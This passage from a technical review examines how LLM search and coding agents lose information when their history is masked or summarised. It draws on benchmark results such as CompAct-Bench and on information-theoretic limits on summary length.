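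The experiments varied the model, from 4 billion to 284 billion parameters, and the search tool, while keeping the rest of the system fixed. The three search tools used on BrowseComp-Plus were BM25, which matches keywords; a general-purpose tool that matches by meaning; and AgentIR, which its developers tuned for search agents. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Search tool | Accuracy with full history | Accuracy with masking | Extra tool calls per question |
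|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | BM25 | 23.6% | 29.9% | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | AgentIR | 48.1% | 58.9% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | AgentIR | 62.9% | 74.6% | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AgentIR | 72.5% | 76.2% | 21.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AgentIR | 79.4% | 79.5% | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AgentIR | 80.5% | 84.3% | 57.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | AgentIR | 80.7% | 79.6% | 48.3 |

The gain was largest, at 11.7 points, when a good search tool was paired with a moderately accurate model. Gains with BM25 were smaller, between 2.7 and 6.6 points, because $P(R)$ in the formula is then too low for better use of the evidence to help much. The strongest models gained little or nothing, apparently because they could already ignore irrelevant text, like the reader in the invented example that takes in 35 passages.

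The pattern has exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 3.8 points from a starting accuracy of 80.5%, while OpenResearcher, a model trained for search, gained only 2.6 points from 68.6%. Size doesn't explain the differences either, since the two 35-billion-parameter models have the same architecture and differ mainly in training. Zhang and colleagues call their scheme descriptive rather than predictive, and using a model's accuracy alone to decide whether to mask would be risky.

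The largest loss was on GAIA, a live-web benchmark, where GPT-OSS-120B fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. If the test used the 103-question text-only subset that Yen and colleagues used, the loss is five questions, and chance may account for part of it. On xBench-DeepSearch, another live-web benchmark, the same model gained 8.0 points from a starting score of 70.0%.

Masking makes each call shorter but usually leads to more calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents made between 20 and 92 extra tool calls per question. Zhang and colleagues compared individual questions with and without masking. For Qwen3.5-35B with AgentIR, about three questions changed from wrong to right for every one that changed from right to wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B the ratio was about one to one, so the average change was almost zero even though masking turned many right answers wrong. Compared with runs without masking, agents used fewer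 input tokens in total on questions that changed from wrong to right, but many more on questions that changed from right to wrong, as they searched again for evidence they had already seen.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from better use of evidence and how much from the additional searching. Zhang and colleagues report what share of the supporting documents the masked runs found, but they don't report it for the other runs in their main comparison. Without it, we can't separate the two factors in the formula, which is roughly possible for SLIM.

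Measurements of attention suggest why deleting old results often does little harm. Tool results made up more than 85% of the text in these histories but received 25.6% of the attention when the model began a new step of reasoning. The model's own earlier reasoning received 53.7%. The latest tool result received about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each. The agents also seldom reopened pages from the middle of a run. They seem to take what they need from a page when they first read it, write it into their reasoning and work from that. But even a small share of attention can fall on a decisive sentence, and masking old results led the agents to get some questions wrong that they had otherwise answered correctly.

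These findings apply only in part to summaries. Masking old results leaves an agent with all its own reasoning and a way to return to every page, whereas compaction may remove both. There is some evidence that masking can rival summarising. *The Complexity Trap* compared the two methods on software repairs, using five model configurations, and found masking just as efficient. For search, the evidence is mixed. SLIM did better on BrowseComp when it summarised old results than when it discarded them, but that test discarded the reasoning too. In the ReSum experiments, summaries clearly beat simple deletion only when a trained or larger compactor wrote them.

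### Do agents need long contexts at all?

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models could do without very large context windows. On three large open models, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much on a system configured for 256,000 tokens of context as on one configured for 16,000. The paper also argues that neither of the usual reasons for a long context is sufficient, because a program can store a long input in files and let the model read selected parts, and a model working on a task with many steps rarely needs the entire record at every step.

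The tests ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of many-step tasks. In most tests, the model summarised its state when the conversation reached a threshold between 12,000 and 36,000 tokens, then continued from the task and the summary. Compared with keeping the full history, this changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. In an extreme version, the model wrote a new summary after every action. Opus 4.5 then solved 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 70.0% with the full history. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4%, compared with 84.4% with the full history.

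The cost savings are less certain than the accuracy figures. Belcak and colleagues estimate that summarising makes the tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but this assumes that providers would charge less for models with short windows. At September 2026 prices, the cost of running SWE-bench Verified with the smallest window fell from $420 to $313 for Opus 4.5 but rose from $168 to $203 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more output when it had to summarise.

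FRAMES is the only one of the six benchmarks that tests search. It has 824 questions that each require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, and the agent searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Summarising lowered accuracy at all four thresholds for both models, by 1.3 to 3.7 points from 81.0% for Opus 4.5 and by 1.5 to 3.3 points from 90.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst results in the overall ranges above therefore come from search. These eight comparisons aren't independent, because each model has only one full-history score, and a lucky full-history run would make all four of that model's summarised runs look worse. Still, summarising never raised accuracy on FRAMES, as it did with several settings on coding.

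Summaries may work better for coding because the agent's work survives outside its history. A repair missing from the summary is still in the file, and the agent can rerun the tests to see what works. A search agent keeps the facts it has gathered only in its history. It can reopen an article, but only if the summary shows that the article was worth reading. FRAMES questions also require facts from several articles, so losing one fact can make the answer wrong.

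The type of summary also matters. Belcak and colleagues found that the best summaries were briefs for the remaining work rather than faithful accounts of what had happened. They contained a nearly verbatim copy of the task, the agent's current activity and next steps, and whatever later steps would need. For the crane question, such a brief might list the port authority's archive as the next place to search but omit the history society's page. That would help with the next search but leave the agent with less evidence to support its final answer.

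Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks need the history. Their example is an agent that records a long series of coin tosses and must later report one of the results. No summary of fixed length can keep every toss as the series grows. They propose storing the complete record outside the context window and giving the agent a tool to read it.

Their tests on long documents support this remedy. Putting the documents in files changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5 and improved it in every test for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's context window, which probably explains its largest gains. In most of these runs, the agent wrote no summary, so the benefit came from selective reading of text that remained available in full. The evidence is therefore stronger for keeping a search agent's context short than for making a summary its only record.

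## What any short summary must lose

A compactor writes its summary before the agent has found the pages that will determine which details matter. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, show with a short argument that some loss is then unavoidable. Let $C(H)$ be the summary of a history $H$. There are far more possible histories than short summaries, so some different histories must share one:

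$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

Suppose two histories, $H_1$ and $H_2$, produce the same summary, but a later question has a different answer under each. A model that receives only the summary has no basis for answering differently, so any fixed answer is wrong for at least one of the histories.

In the crane example, the history society's page mentions a steam crane "which some attribute to Marrow". A second history could be identical except that the page has "which Marrow designed" instead. A compactor could write "Marrow is linked to the steam crane at Port Harrick, which worked until 1953" in both cases. A model with only that summary can't determine whether the attribution is firm or hearsay, however capable it is, because its input no longer contains the difference. A better compactor can change which histories share a summary, ideally grouping those that differ only in details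 nobody will need, but it can't give every history its own summary.

### Counting the bits

How long a summary must be depends on what the agent may need from it. Suppose an agent has marked each of 40 numbered candidates as rejected or still open. The list stays available, so the summary only has to record the marks. There are $2^{40}$ possible sets of marks but only $2^{40} - 1$ strings of 39 bits or fewer, so if summaries are limited to 39 bits, at least two sets of marks must share one. Those two sets differ on at least one candidate, and an agent that relies on the summary for that candidate's status will get it wrong in one of the two cases. A summary that works for every candidate needs 40 bits, one per candidate.

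Accepting some errors lowers the requirement. If the marks are independent and equally likely to be "rejected" or "open", a standard result in information theory relates the share of wrong answers $p$ to the summary's length $B$ and the number of candidates $N$:

$$1 - h(p) \le \frac{B}{N}, \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If the summary has 20 bits for the 40 candidates, at least 11% of answers must be wrong on average. The obvious method, keeping 20 of the marks and guessing the rest, gets 25% wrong.

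The summary also needs fewer bits if fewer questions can come up. Six bits are enough if the agent will only need the number of open candidates, since there are 41 possible values. One bit is enough if the compactor knows which candidate's status the agent will need.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of methods for shortening what a model remembers, states as a general rule that a summary written without knowing the question must be longer by the number of bits it takes to specify the question. This rule doesn't fit the example. Specifying one of 40 candidates takes about 5.3 bits, so under the rule a 6.3-bit summary would do as well as a one-bit summary written with the question known. By the formula above, a 6.3-bit summary would give wrong answers more than a quarter of the time.

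Forty bits is only five characters of plain text, which fits easily in a summary of 2,000 tokens. A fuller record is still small. Suppose the agent has checked each of the 40 candidates against ten clues, and for each check records one of five statuses (confirmed, doubted, rejected, hearsay or guess) and one source page out of the 100,195 in BrowseComp-Plus. That takes about 7,600 bits, or slightly less than a kilobyte. But a compactor writes words and web addresses instead of a dense code, and at roughly 30 tokens per entry, the same 400 entries would take 12,000 tokens. So a search agent probably loses details mostly because readable text uses space inefficiently, and much less because it has reached the theoretical limit.

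### Selecting and rewriting as games

Tirmazi and colleagues turn this kind of counting into a general theory. They describe compaction as a game between a player who shortens the history and an adversary who represents whatever the agent may need later.

In the selection game, the history is a set of items $x_1, \dots, x_N$, such as messages or tool results, and item $x_i$ takes up $s(x_i)$ of the available space. The player keeps a subset $S$ that fits the budget $B$:

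$$\sum_{x_i \in S} s(x_i) \le B.$$

A question then arrives, and the player scores between 0 and 1 according to how well the kept items answer it.

In the generation game, the player may write any message of length $B$ or less, including words that appear nowhere in the history. The player's strategy consists of a condenser, which turns the history into the message, and an interpreter, which answers the question from the message alone. In a search agent, the compactor is the condenser and the executor is the interpreter.

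The theory measures the average error if the history and question come from a known probability distribution. Otherwise, it measures the worst-case error, on a history and question that the adversary picks without seeing what the player kept.

Generation can do anything that selection can, because a generated message can list the kept items. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that generation sometimes needs much less space. In their example, there are $n$ possible items, where $n$ is a power of two and each item takes $\log_2 n$ bits to write out. The history contains some of them, and the later question is which ones. A generator can use one bit per possible item to record whether it appears, or $n$ bits in total. A selector that must never be wrong needs $n \log_2 n$ bits. With 1,024 possible items, the generator uses 1,024 bits and the selector needs 10,240.

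Another counting argument proves the selector's requirement. Since the selector must always be right, no two histories can produce the same selection. There are $2^n$ possible histories and $2^n$ possible selections, so every selection must come from some history, including the selection that contains all $n$ items. A selector can only keep items that were in the history, so this selection must come from the history with all $n$ items, which the selector does not shorten.

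The factor of $\log_2 n$ shows what is possible in the worst case with no errors allowed, so it doesn't predict how much an ordinary summary would save. The generator's code also works only if the interpreter has the same numbered list of possible items. A compactor that writes out the names of rejected candidates gets none of this benefit, but it would get some by numbering the candidates once and writing "still open: 3, 17, 22".

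### A summary as a one-way message

The central result of Tirmazi and colleagues connects compaction to communication complexity, a decades-old branch of computer science. Roughgarden's lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describe its simplest setting. Alice and Bob each have a piece of information that the other can't see. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then answer a question that depends on both pieces. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length, in bits, of the longest message Alice might have to send under the best possible scheme. If Bob is allowed to be wrong sometimes, the definition sets a limit on how often.

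Tirmazi and colleagues compare a summary to a message from Alice, who has the history, to Bob, who has the later question. They prove that the shortest summary that keeps the error at or below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so. Any compaction method is also a communication scheme, because Alice can use the condenser to write the message and Bob can use the interpreter to read it. The message is then as long as the summary, and the answer is the same for every history and question. Any communication scheme can likewise be used as a compaction method, so neither minimum length can be smaller than the other. If a method makes random choices, Alice and Bob can use the same random digits. The two methods then match for every sequence of digits, and so they match on average.

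This proof does little more than rename the same two functions, but it lets us apply known results about messages to summaries. The 40 candidates, for example, are a case of Index, a problem in which Alice has $n$ bits and Bob needs one whose position Alice doesn't know. Roughgarden's notes include a proof that even a randomised summary that is allowed occasional errors can't use far fewer than $n$ bits. For $n$ of at least 300, a message of $n/10$ bits or fewer leads to a wrong answer at least one time in eight when Alice's bits and Bob's position are random.

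Tirmazi and colleagues give an example from programming. An agent lists the outside packages that a piece of software uses, and compaction follows. The user then asks whether any of the packages appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. The user's list might contain just one package, and it could be any package at all, so the summary must determine the original set exactly. For $N$ packages out of $|U|$ that exist, this takes at least

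$$N \log_2 \frac{|U|}{N}$$

bits. With 200 packages out of about 4 million, the minimum is roughly 2,900 bits, compared with 4,400 for writing out a 22-bit code for each package. A search agent would face the same problem if it had ruled out many people and later found a list of authors, and needed to check whether any of them was someone it had already ruled out.

### A test with 15,000 web addresses

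The theory gives the shortest possible summary for some kinds of question, so researchers can compare a real compactor with the best possible one. Tirmazi and colleagues did this for membership questions, which ask whether an item was in a set. They compared the compactor with a Bloom filter, a compact, near-optimal way of storing a set.

A Bloom filter starts as a row of zeros. To add an item, a program runs it through several hash functions, fixed formulas that each turn the item into an apparently random position in the row, and changes the digits at those positions to ones. To check an item later, the program looks at the same positions. If any digit is still zero, the item was never added. If all are ones, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set those digits. The filter can therefore produce false positives but not false negatives.

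For $N$ items and a false-positive rate $\varepsilon$, the filter needs about

$$1.44\,N \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. With 15,000 items and a rate of 1%, that is 1.44 × 15,000 × 6.64, or about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes). The theoretical minimum is about 100,000 bits.

Tirmazi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to test Anthropic's Compaction, a service that summarises a conversation on the company's servers once it passes a chosen length. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the conversation and set the trigger at 50,000 tokens, the lowest value the service allows. The addresses came from a public dataset of ordinary and malicious sites, and many shared domains or patterns, which should make them easier to compress than random strings.

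Instead of using the default instruction, Tirmazi and colleagues told the model to expect membership questions, asked it to minimise wrong answers and let it use any representation. They then asked 200 questions, each in a separate request that contained only the summary. Half were about addresses on the list, and half were about addresses from the same dataset that were not on it. They ran the test three times with different samples, and once more as a control with the full list left in the context.

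| Run | Size of the text kept | Listed addresses denied | Unlisted addresses accepted | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 14,300 bits | 97% | 4% | 50.5% |
| Summary 2 | 13,600 bits | 79% | 28% | 53.5% |
| Summary 3 | 14,800 bits | 63% | 48% | 55.5% |
| Control, full list | 7,280,000 bits | 4% | 0% | 2.0% |

Guessing would be wrong half the time, and with only 200 questions per run, all three results are consistent with guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size would be wrong about a third of the time. In the control, Opus 4.8 could answer these questions when it had the list, so the summary caused the failure.

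The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list: imitations of PayPal pages, files that spread malware, well-known sites such as Wikipedia, and many pages about Montreal and hockey. They also included a plan to judge each new address by its resemblance to these types. But the unlisted addresses came from the same dataset and resembled these types just as closely, so the descriptions, though accurate, were useless for identifying which addresses were on the list. The same could happen to a search agent whose summary records that it "checked several engineers' obituaries" without naming the engineers.

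The test does not show that the compactor reached the theoretical limit. The instruction set no maximum length, yet the summaries were only about 1,800 characters long, a tenth of the size of a Bloom filter with a 1% false-positive rate. Only about 30 of the 15,000 addresses would fit in that space, so copying them out would have achieved almost nothing. Only a dense code could have helped, and to produce one, the model would have had to apply hash functions to all 15,000 addresses without running a program. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that a lower limit on length applies to every compactor, but the existence of a short code does not mean that a language model can write or read it. They suggest giving the model a tool that maintains such a code outside its context. If a search agent only needs to know whether it has already opened a page, an ordinary program could store the full list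 of addresses and check it.

They also present the test as a snapshot of one service, model and type of question. Anthropic now recommends a newer version of the service, in which the developer decides when to summarise and can keep recent turns word for word. It might do no better on this test, because the model would still have to turn a long list into a short text.

Losing information can lead to confident errors instead of admissions of ignorance. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study which errors are optimal for a limited memory that must distinguish a few true statements from a vast number of plausible false ones. If each answer is scored by the probability the memory assigned to the truth, the best strategy for a given amount of memory is to give high confidence to all the true statements and equally high confidence to some of the false ones.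 Expressing doubt about every statement would score worse. A Bloom filter makes the same kind of error, since it accepts every member of a set and some non-members. Guo and Li's experiments concern facts that models learn in training, but the mathematics would apply to any limited memory. In the Anthropic test, the summaries warned that many answers would be wrong, but the questions allowed only yes or no.

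### How search differs from the model

A compactor for a search agent usually has the user's question, which can greatly reduce what it needs to keep. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) studies recurrent language models, which read a text from start to end with a fixed amount of memory. Such a model needs to remember only the fact that answers the question if the question comes before the document, but every fact the question might concern if the document comes first. When Arora and colleagues repeated the whole prompt, so that the model read the document a second time with the question already in memory, accuracy rose by an average of 11 points across 16 models and six tasks. But repetition also raised the accuracy of two transformers, which have no such memory limit, by 8.6 and 10.0 points, so knowing what to remember can explain only part of the gain.

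Even so, the user's question doesn't show the compactor which leads will matter later, such as E. Lorne in the crane example. The theory's "later question" corresponds to the intermediate questions a search agent must answer. These are far fewer than the possible questions about the history, but nobody knows them in advance.

The largest losses in the theory also come from worst cases, and ordinary searches are not chosen to be worst cases. The 40 candidates require 40 bits because every combination of marks is possible and the agent may need any of them. If the agent has rejected all but two, and the compactor and the executor can both rely on this, only 780 combinations are possible and 10 bits are enough. A written summary can convey the same information by naming the two open candidates. The equivalence with one-way messages still holds in such cases if the probabilities are known, but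 they rarely are for a real search, so experiments are needed to measure how much agents lose in practice.

Someone checking an answer may act more like an adversary than the agent's own search does. A careful checker reads the summary and then asks about whatever seems poorly supported, such as the source for a claim about the crane. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how long a summary must be when the questioner reads it before choosing a question. The summary must be at least as long as their worst-case limit, because this questioner could ignore it and ask the same hard question as before.

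Their model also covers only one round of compaction, but a long search may involve many. They call this the most favourable case for the agent, because a later summary made from an earlier one can only lose more of the original history. They also leave open how the error grows over several rounds.

Finally, the limits apply only while the model has to answer from the summary alone. In the Index problem, Bob could escape the limit by telling Alice which bit he needs. With 40 candidates, his request takes 6 bits and her reply takes one, and no summary of the other 39 is necessary. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, prove a similar result for agents that can reload old text. Suppose a history contains $N$ independent passages of $k$ bits each, the agent can keep $B$ bits, and it learns only afterwards which passage it must reproduce exactly. Without access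 to the originals,

$$P(\text{correct}) \le \frac{B}{Nk} + \frac{1}{k}.$$

With 40 passages of 1,000 bits each and a summary of 10,000 bits, the agent can reproduce the requested passage exactly at most 25.1% of the time. If it can reload the passage once it learns which one it needs, it can succeed every time, provided its context has room for the instructions, a short reference to each passage and the passage itself. Exact reproduction is harder than answering a question, but a search agent can also go back for details its summary left out if the summary includes the addresses of its sources, the pages are still available and the agent has some reason to open the right one.

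## What evidence is left out, and what that costs

When a summary omits something a search agent needs, the agent can sometimes find it again with a few extra searches. The omission prevents a correct answer only if the agent runs out of steps or never learns that anything is missing. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both the extra searches and the lost answers by interrupting runs that had succeeded, replacing the history with a summary and letting the agent try to finish.

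### Interrupting successful runs

Chen and colleagues had a fixed agent attempt each candidate task three times and kept only the tasks it solved every time. This left 200 tasks: 79 questions from BrowseComp, 96 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 25 workplace tasks from an internal benchmark. For each task, they picked one successful run as the reference. Claude Opus 4.8 was the executor for the search questions and the software repairs.

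If the reference run took $T$ actions, the cut came after action

$$b = \lfloor sT \rfloor, \qquad s \in \{0.25,\ 0.50,\ 0.75\}.$$

Each task has only one cut, so the three cuts involve different questions. The compactor reduced the history before the cut, $H_b$, to a summary, $M_b$, with about a tenth as many characters. Models rarely hit a length target on the first attempt, so a program kept returning the draft to be shortened or extended, up to 30 times, until the retention ratio (summary length divided by history length) was between 0.097 and 0.103. About 87% of the summaries ended up in that range, so length can explain little of the difference between compactors.

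The instruction listed key facts, decisions, tool results and any context the task still needed, but not sources, doubts or failed searches.

The executor then resumed with the original question, the summary and at most $T - b$ further actions, the number the reference run had used after the cut. For example, if a 40-action run was cut at 75%, the executor had 10 actions left. A continuation counted as a success only if the executor submitted an answer within this limit and the judge, another model, accepted it.

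The search histories were short, averaging 8,200 tokens at the first cut, 15,800 at the second and 29,300 at the third. Few working systems would summarise so early, and a summary one-tenth the length of a 29,300-token history has only about 2,900 tokens. The benchmark therefore tests heavy compression of short histories, and its scores may not apply to an agent that reduces 200,000 tokens to 10,000.

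### What the summaries saved

The executor answered 62.0% of the search questions when it used summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve compactors. Gemini 3.8 Flash was second at 57.0%, and the two weakest, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, were both at 31.6%. The average was about 43%. The executor, tools, questions and action limits were the same throughout, so apart from chance, the 30-point gap between best and worst (24 questions) comes from the summaries. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, since the 95% intervals do not overlap (51.9% to 72.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 21.5% to 41.8% for the weakest two).

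Chen and colleagues also ran the executor with no history and no summary, under the same action limits, to see what the summaries contributed. The rows with a summary are averages over the twelve compactors.

| Task and starting point | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, question only | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, question and summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
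| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, files as edited before the cut, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, files as edited before the cut, and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

At the last cut, a summary raised search accuracy from 7.4% to 34.6%, but the gain depends on the compactor. GLM 5.2's summaries led to 2 correct answers out of 27 at that cut, the same number as with no summary.

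Search accuracy fell as the cut moved later, while coding accuracy rose. Eleven of the twelve compactors did worse on search at the last cut than at the first, and all twelve did better on coding. Belcak and colleagues' results had already suggested a reason: a coding agent's work survives in its files. In a direct test at the last cut, an executor with no summary solved 71.9% of the repairs if it started from the edited files and 15.6% if it started from the original ones. By then 88% of the reference runs had made at least one edit, so the executor could usually see at least part of the solution in the files. A search leaves no such record on the web, so the candidates an agent has excluded, the clues it has confirmed and the pages it meant to open exist only in its history.

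One of the coding cases shows that where information is stored matters more than the type of task. An agent was fixing an algebra program that lost a factor of a polynomial. Before the cut, it had found the cause and a function that would help with the repair, but it had changed nothing, so its findings existed only in the history. Eight of the twelve summaries named the function, and four of the eight executors that received them finished the repair within the eight actions allowed. The other four summaries gave the correct diagnosis but omitted the function, and none of the executors that received them finished. The one whose run the paper describes in detail spent its first five actions finding the function again.

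Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same pattern in much longer programming and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each performed about as well when summarising started at 160,000 tokens as when it started at 380,000, which Salle and colleagues attribute to progress being saved on disk. However, on tasks that required rebuilding a program from scratch, the first summary dropped on average about one of three rules against cheating. The rules appeared only in the user's first message and, like a search agent's evidence, could not be recovered from the agent's files.

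The late cuts are harder for another reason as well. An executor with a useless summary has to redo more of the search in fewer actions, and the first row of the table shows how steeply accuracy falls from that alone. The summaries' contribution, the difference between the first two rows, barely changes: 26.0, 27.2 and 27.2 points. The history itself ought to be worth more as a run nears its end. Suppose an executor with the full history would always have succeeded. The share of the history's value that the summary preserved is then

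$$\frac{\text{accuracy with summary} - \text{accuracy without}}{100\% - \text{accuracy without}},$$

or 36% at the first cut, 32% at the second and 29% at the third. If the full history would have led to success only 75% of the time, the shares are 54%, 46% and 40%. Either way the summaries seem to preserve a somewhat smaller share of a longer search, but the baselines rest on only 7, 4 and 2 correct answers, so the trend is uncertain.

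### What the summaries omitted

Accuracy doesn't show which information was missing. For that, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol read each history before it saw any summary and list the separate pieces of information that an agent would need to continue. It listed 28 per task on average, of four kinds. In the crane example, they might include:

- a fact, such as the crane's working until 1953
- progress, such as having already read E. Lorne's obituary
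- epistemic status (how well established a claim is), such as Marrow's link to the crane being hearsay
- a constraint, such as the requirement that the crane still worked in 1950

GPT-5.6-Sol then checked each summary against the list. Across the three task types and twelve compactors, it classified 69.1% of the items as preserved, 25.3% as omitted and 5.6% as distorted.

Keeping 69% of the needed information in 10% of the text is quite good and confirms that most of a history is dispensable, but a typical summary still lacks about seven items and gets one or two wrong. A long question may depend on several items together. If each item survived independently with probability 0.691, a summary would contain two particular items 48% of the time and three particular items 33% of the time. Real compactors should do better because they can prioritise the most important items, and executors can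 search for what is missing.

Many omissions are harmless, so Chen and colleagues call an omission critical only if the missing item is an important specific fact, piece of evidence or identifier that the executor cannot get from the rest of its context. Leaving out the name of Port Harrick would be a critical omission because the question does not mention it, but shortening a description of the history society's page would not.

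Critical omissions appeared in 48% of the failed continuations that ended early and 49% of those that ran out of actions. Failed continuations were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work when the summary had a critical omission. No other combination of error and behaviour in the study showed a larger difference. Overall, 54.8% of failed continuations repeated completed work, which implies roughly 64% with a critical omission and 46% without. The executor probably repeats a search because it does not know that the agent has already run it, or lacks the results.

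These figures describe only failures. Chen and colleagues do not report how often successful continuations started from summaries with critical omissions, so the figures cannot show that omissions make failure more likely. Harder questions might also lead to both more omissions and more repetition.

An experiment on an earlier stage of condensing gives more direct evidence. *Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a search agent on BrowseComp-Plus. A small model picks one passage from each retrieved page, and the agent sees only those passages. Qian and colleagues identified 370 passages available to the small model that supported the answer or one of the clues. The agent never received 42.7% of them. They then replayed runs up to the first point where the small model had left out such a passage, and let the agent continue in two versions, one with the original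 passages and one with a single passage replaced by a supporting passage from the same page.

In 30 of these cases, the original passages contained no support. Exchanging them raised success from 63.3% to 80.0% and cut the number of later search steps from 10.7 to 3.9. In another 25 cases, the agent had received only some of the support, and success was 88.0% with or without the exchange. Omitting evidence therefore matters most when the other results contain no support.

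The effect on searching is better established than the effect on answers. The gain in success was five questions, all from the first of two batches of cases. In the second batch, of 11 cases, success did not change, but the agent still needed about half as many further search steps. An agent with plenty of steps left can often make up for lost evidence by searching more.

In one of Chen and colleagues' shortest cases, the cut came after seven actions and left only three. The question asks for the name of a yacht in a 2014 magazine item about a seabird that attacked the yacht's flag. By the time of the cut, the results were full of machine-written spam that repeated a false name, and the agent had noted that these pages were unreliable. The correct name had appeared twice, in the listing of a spam page. Nine of the twelve summaries left it out, and the other three mentioned it only as part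 of the spam. None of the executors searched for it, and all of them ran out of actions, although at least two had reached a listing for the real magazine.

This omission is hard to fault, because discarding text that the agent has identified as spam is normally right, and nothing in the history marked the correct name as important. The loss became visible only after the reference run found the real magazine.

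### Two unopened search results

The longest search in the benchmark, which Chen and colleagues call Case B, went differently. The task was to find who published a journal article about a literary critic. The clues to the critic's identity were an academic's tribute and a yearly event at a university founded in the eighteenth century. The article was described by its length, its position in the journal and its discussion of women's place in one of the critic's books.

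The agent searched for 145 rounds without settling on a candidate, producing about 703,000 characters of history, nearly all of it lists of search results. It considered around fifty critics, among them Harold Bloom, Lionel Trilling and John Ruskin. Two of its early searches had returned what it needed. Round 3 returned an obituary of the Nigerian writer Chinua Achebe, which included a tribute from a colleague at Brown University in almost the same words as the question. Round 22 returned the article itself, on women in Achebe's work. The agent opened neither. It tried a single query about Achebe in round 95, got no results and moved on.

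Each compactor then had to condense this history to at most about 70,000 characters. GPT-5.6-Sol's summary connected the two results. It named Achebe, the article and the likely publisher, recorded that the agent had never opened the article, and marked the whole chain as unconfirmed. It also gave the wrong volume, year and page range for the article. Because the summary presented these details as probable, the executor checked them on the journal's site, corrected them and answered correctly after three actions.

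The other eleven summaries did not mention the article. Ten of them listed Achebe only as one name among dozens, and one omitted him. Several were almost as long as GPT-5.6-Sol's, so lack of space does not explain the omission. With ten of these eleven summaries, executors still found the answer, in 9 to 30 actions. The reference run had needed 49 actions from the same point. Its agent returned to Achebe in round 155 but did not recognise the article as one it had seen before until round 189.

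The remaining summary, by GLM 5.2, led to failure. Several spam pages in this search described the critic as the seven-letter answer to a crossword clue, and the summary included this false detail. The executor began with Jacques Derrida, citing the seven letters as a reason, then tried other candidates and used all 49 actions without pursuing Achebe. Qwen 3.7 Plus's summary also included the false clue, but that executor recovered and succeeded after 17 actions.

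Overlooked evidence of this kind is common. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 25.0% of 1,243 failed runs from eight open models, the correct answer had appeared word for word in the retrieved text. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and reports that, depending on the agent, between 36% and 52% of errors came after a search had returned at least one document with enough information to derive the answer. A compactor that rereads the history therefore often has overlooked evidence to find, but in Case B only one in twelve found it, with all the models set to reason at length.

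In Case B, GPT-5.6-Sol was doing research, because it drew an inference that the agent had missed. The success of the other ten executors is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the summaries, which reduced a huge history to a compact map of candidates. This is plausible, since the reference run was working through 703,000 characters of mostly useless results. But a fresh start may have been enough, even without a summary. The executor had solved this question three times out of three, and a limit of 49 actions is generous compared with most of the benchmark. The paper doesn't give the result for this question without a summary, which would help decide between the two explanations.

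Case B also shows a weakness in the audit. The shares of preserved, omitted and distorted items cover only the information that GPT-5.6-Sol listed as necessary. If it overlooked the unopened article when it compiled the list, as most of the compactors did, leaving the article out would not have changed those shares. GPT-5.6-Sol could later record errors that the list did not cover, but it would have had to notice the article then.

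### How much of the failure comes from the summaries

The executor had solved each of the 79 search questions in all three attempts, but after compaction it solved only 43% of them on average. The summaries probably caused a good deal less than the full 57-point drop, for two reasons.

The first is the choice of tasks. CompAct-Bench excludes questions the executor fails, so the reference runs all succeeded and compaction could only match them or do worse. An agent would answer some questions correctly only with a shorter history, as Zhang and colleagues found when they masked old tool results, but such gains cannot appear in the benchmark's scores.

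The action limit is probably more important. Most failed search continuations ran out of actions rather than submitting a wrong answer. The share that used up all their actions was 91.6% overall and 96% at the last cut. About 8% of the search summaries contained the answer, but 40% of the continuations from those summaries still failed, all by running out of actions.

The limit comes from one successful run, and another run on the same question could easily take longer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated attempts at the same software repair diverge early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, and then follow different strategies. If two continuations from the same full history are equally likely to be the longer one, ignoring ties, the new continuation would be longer than the old one half the time. It would then fail under CompAct-Bench's rule even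 though it had lost no information. The real proportion is unknown and may well be lower.

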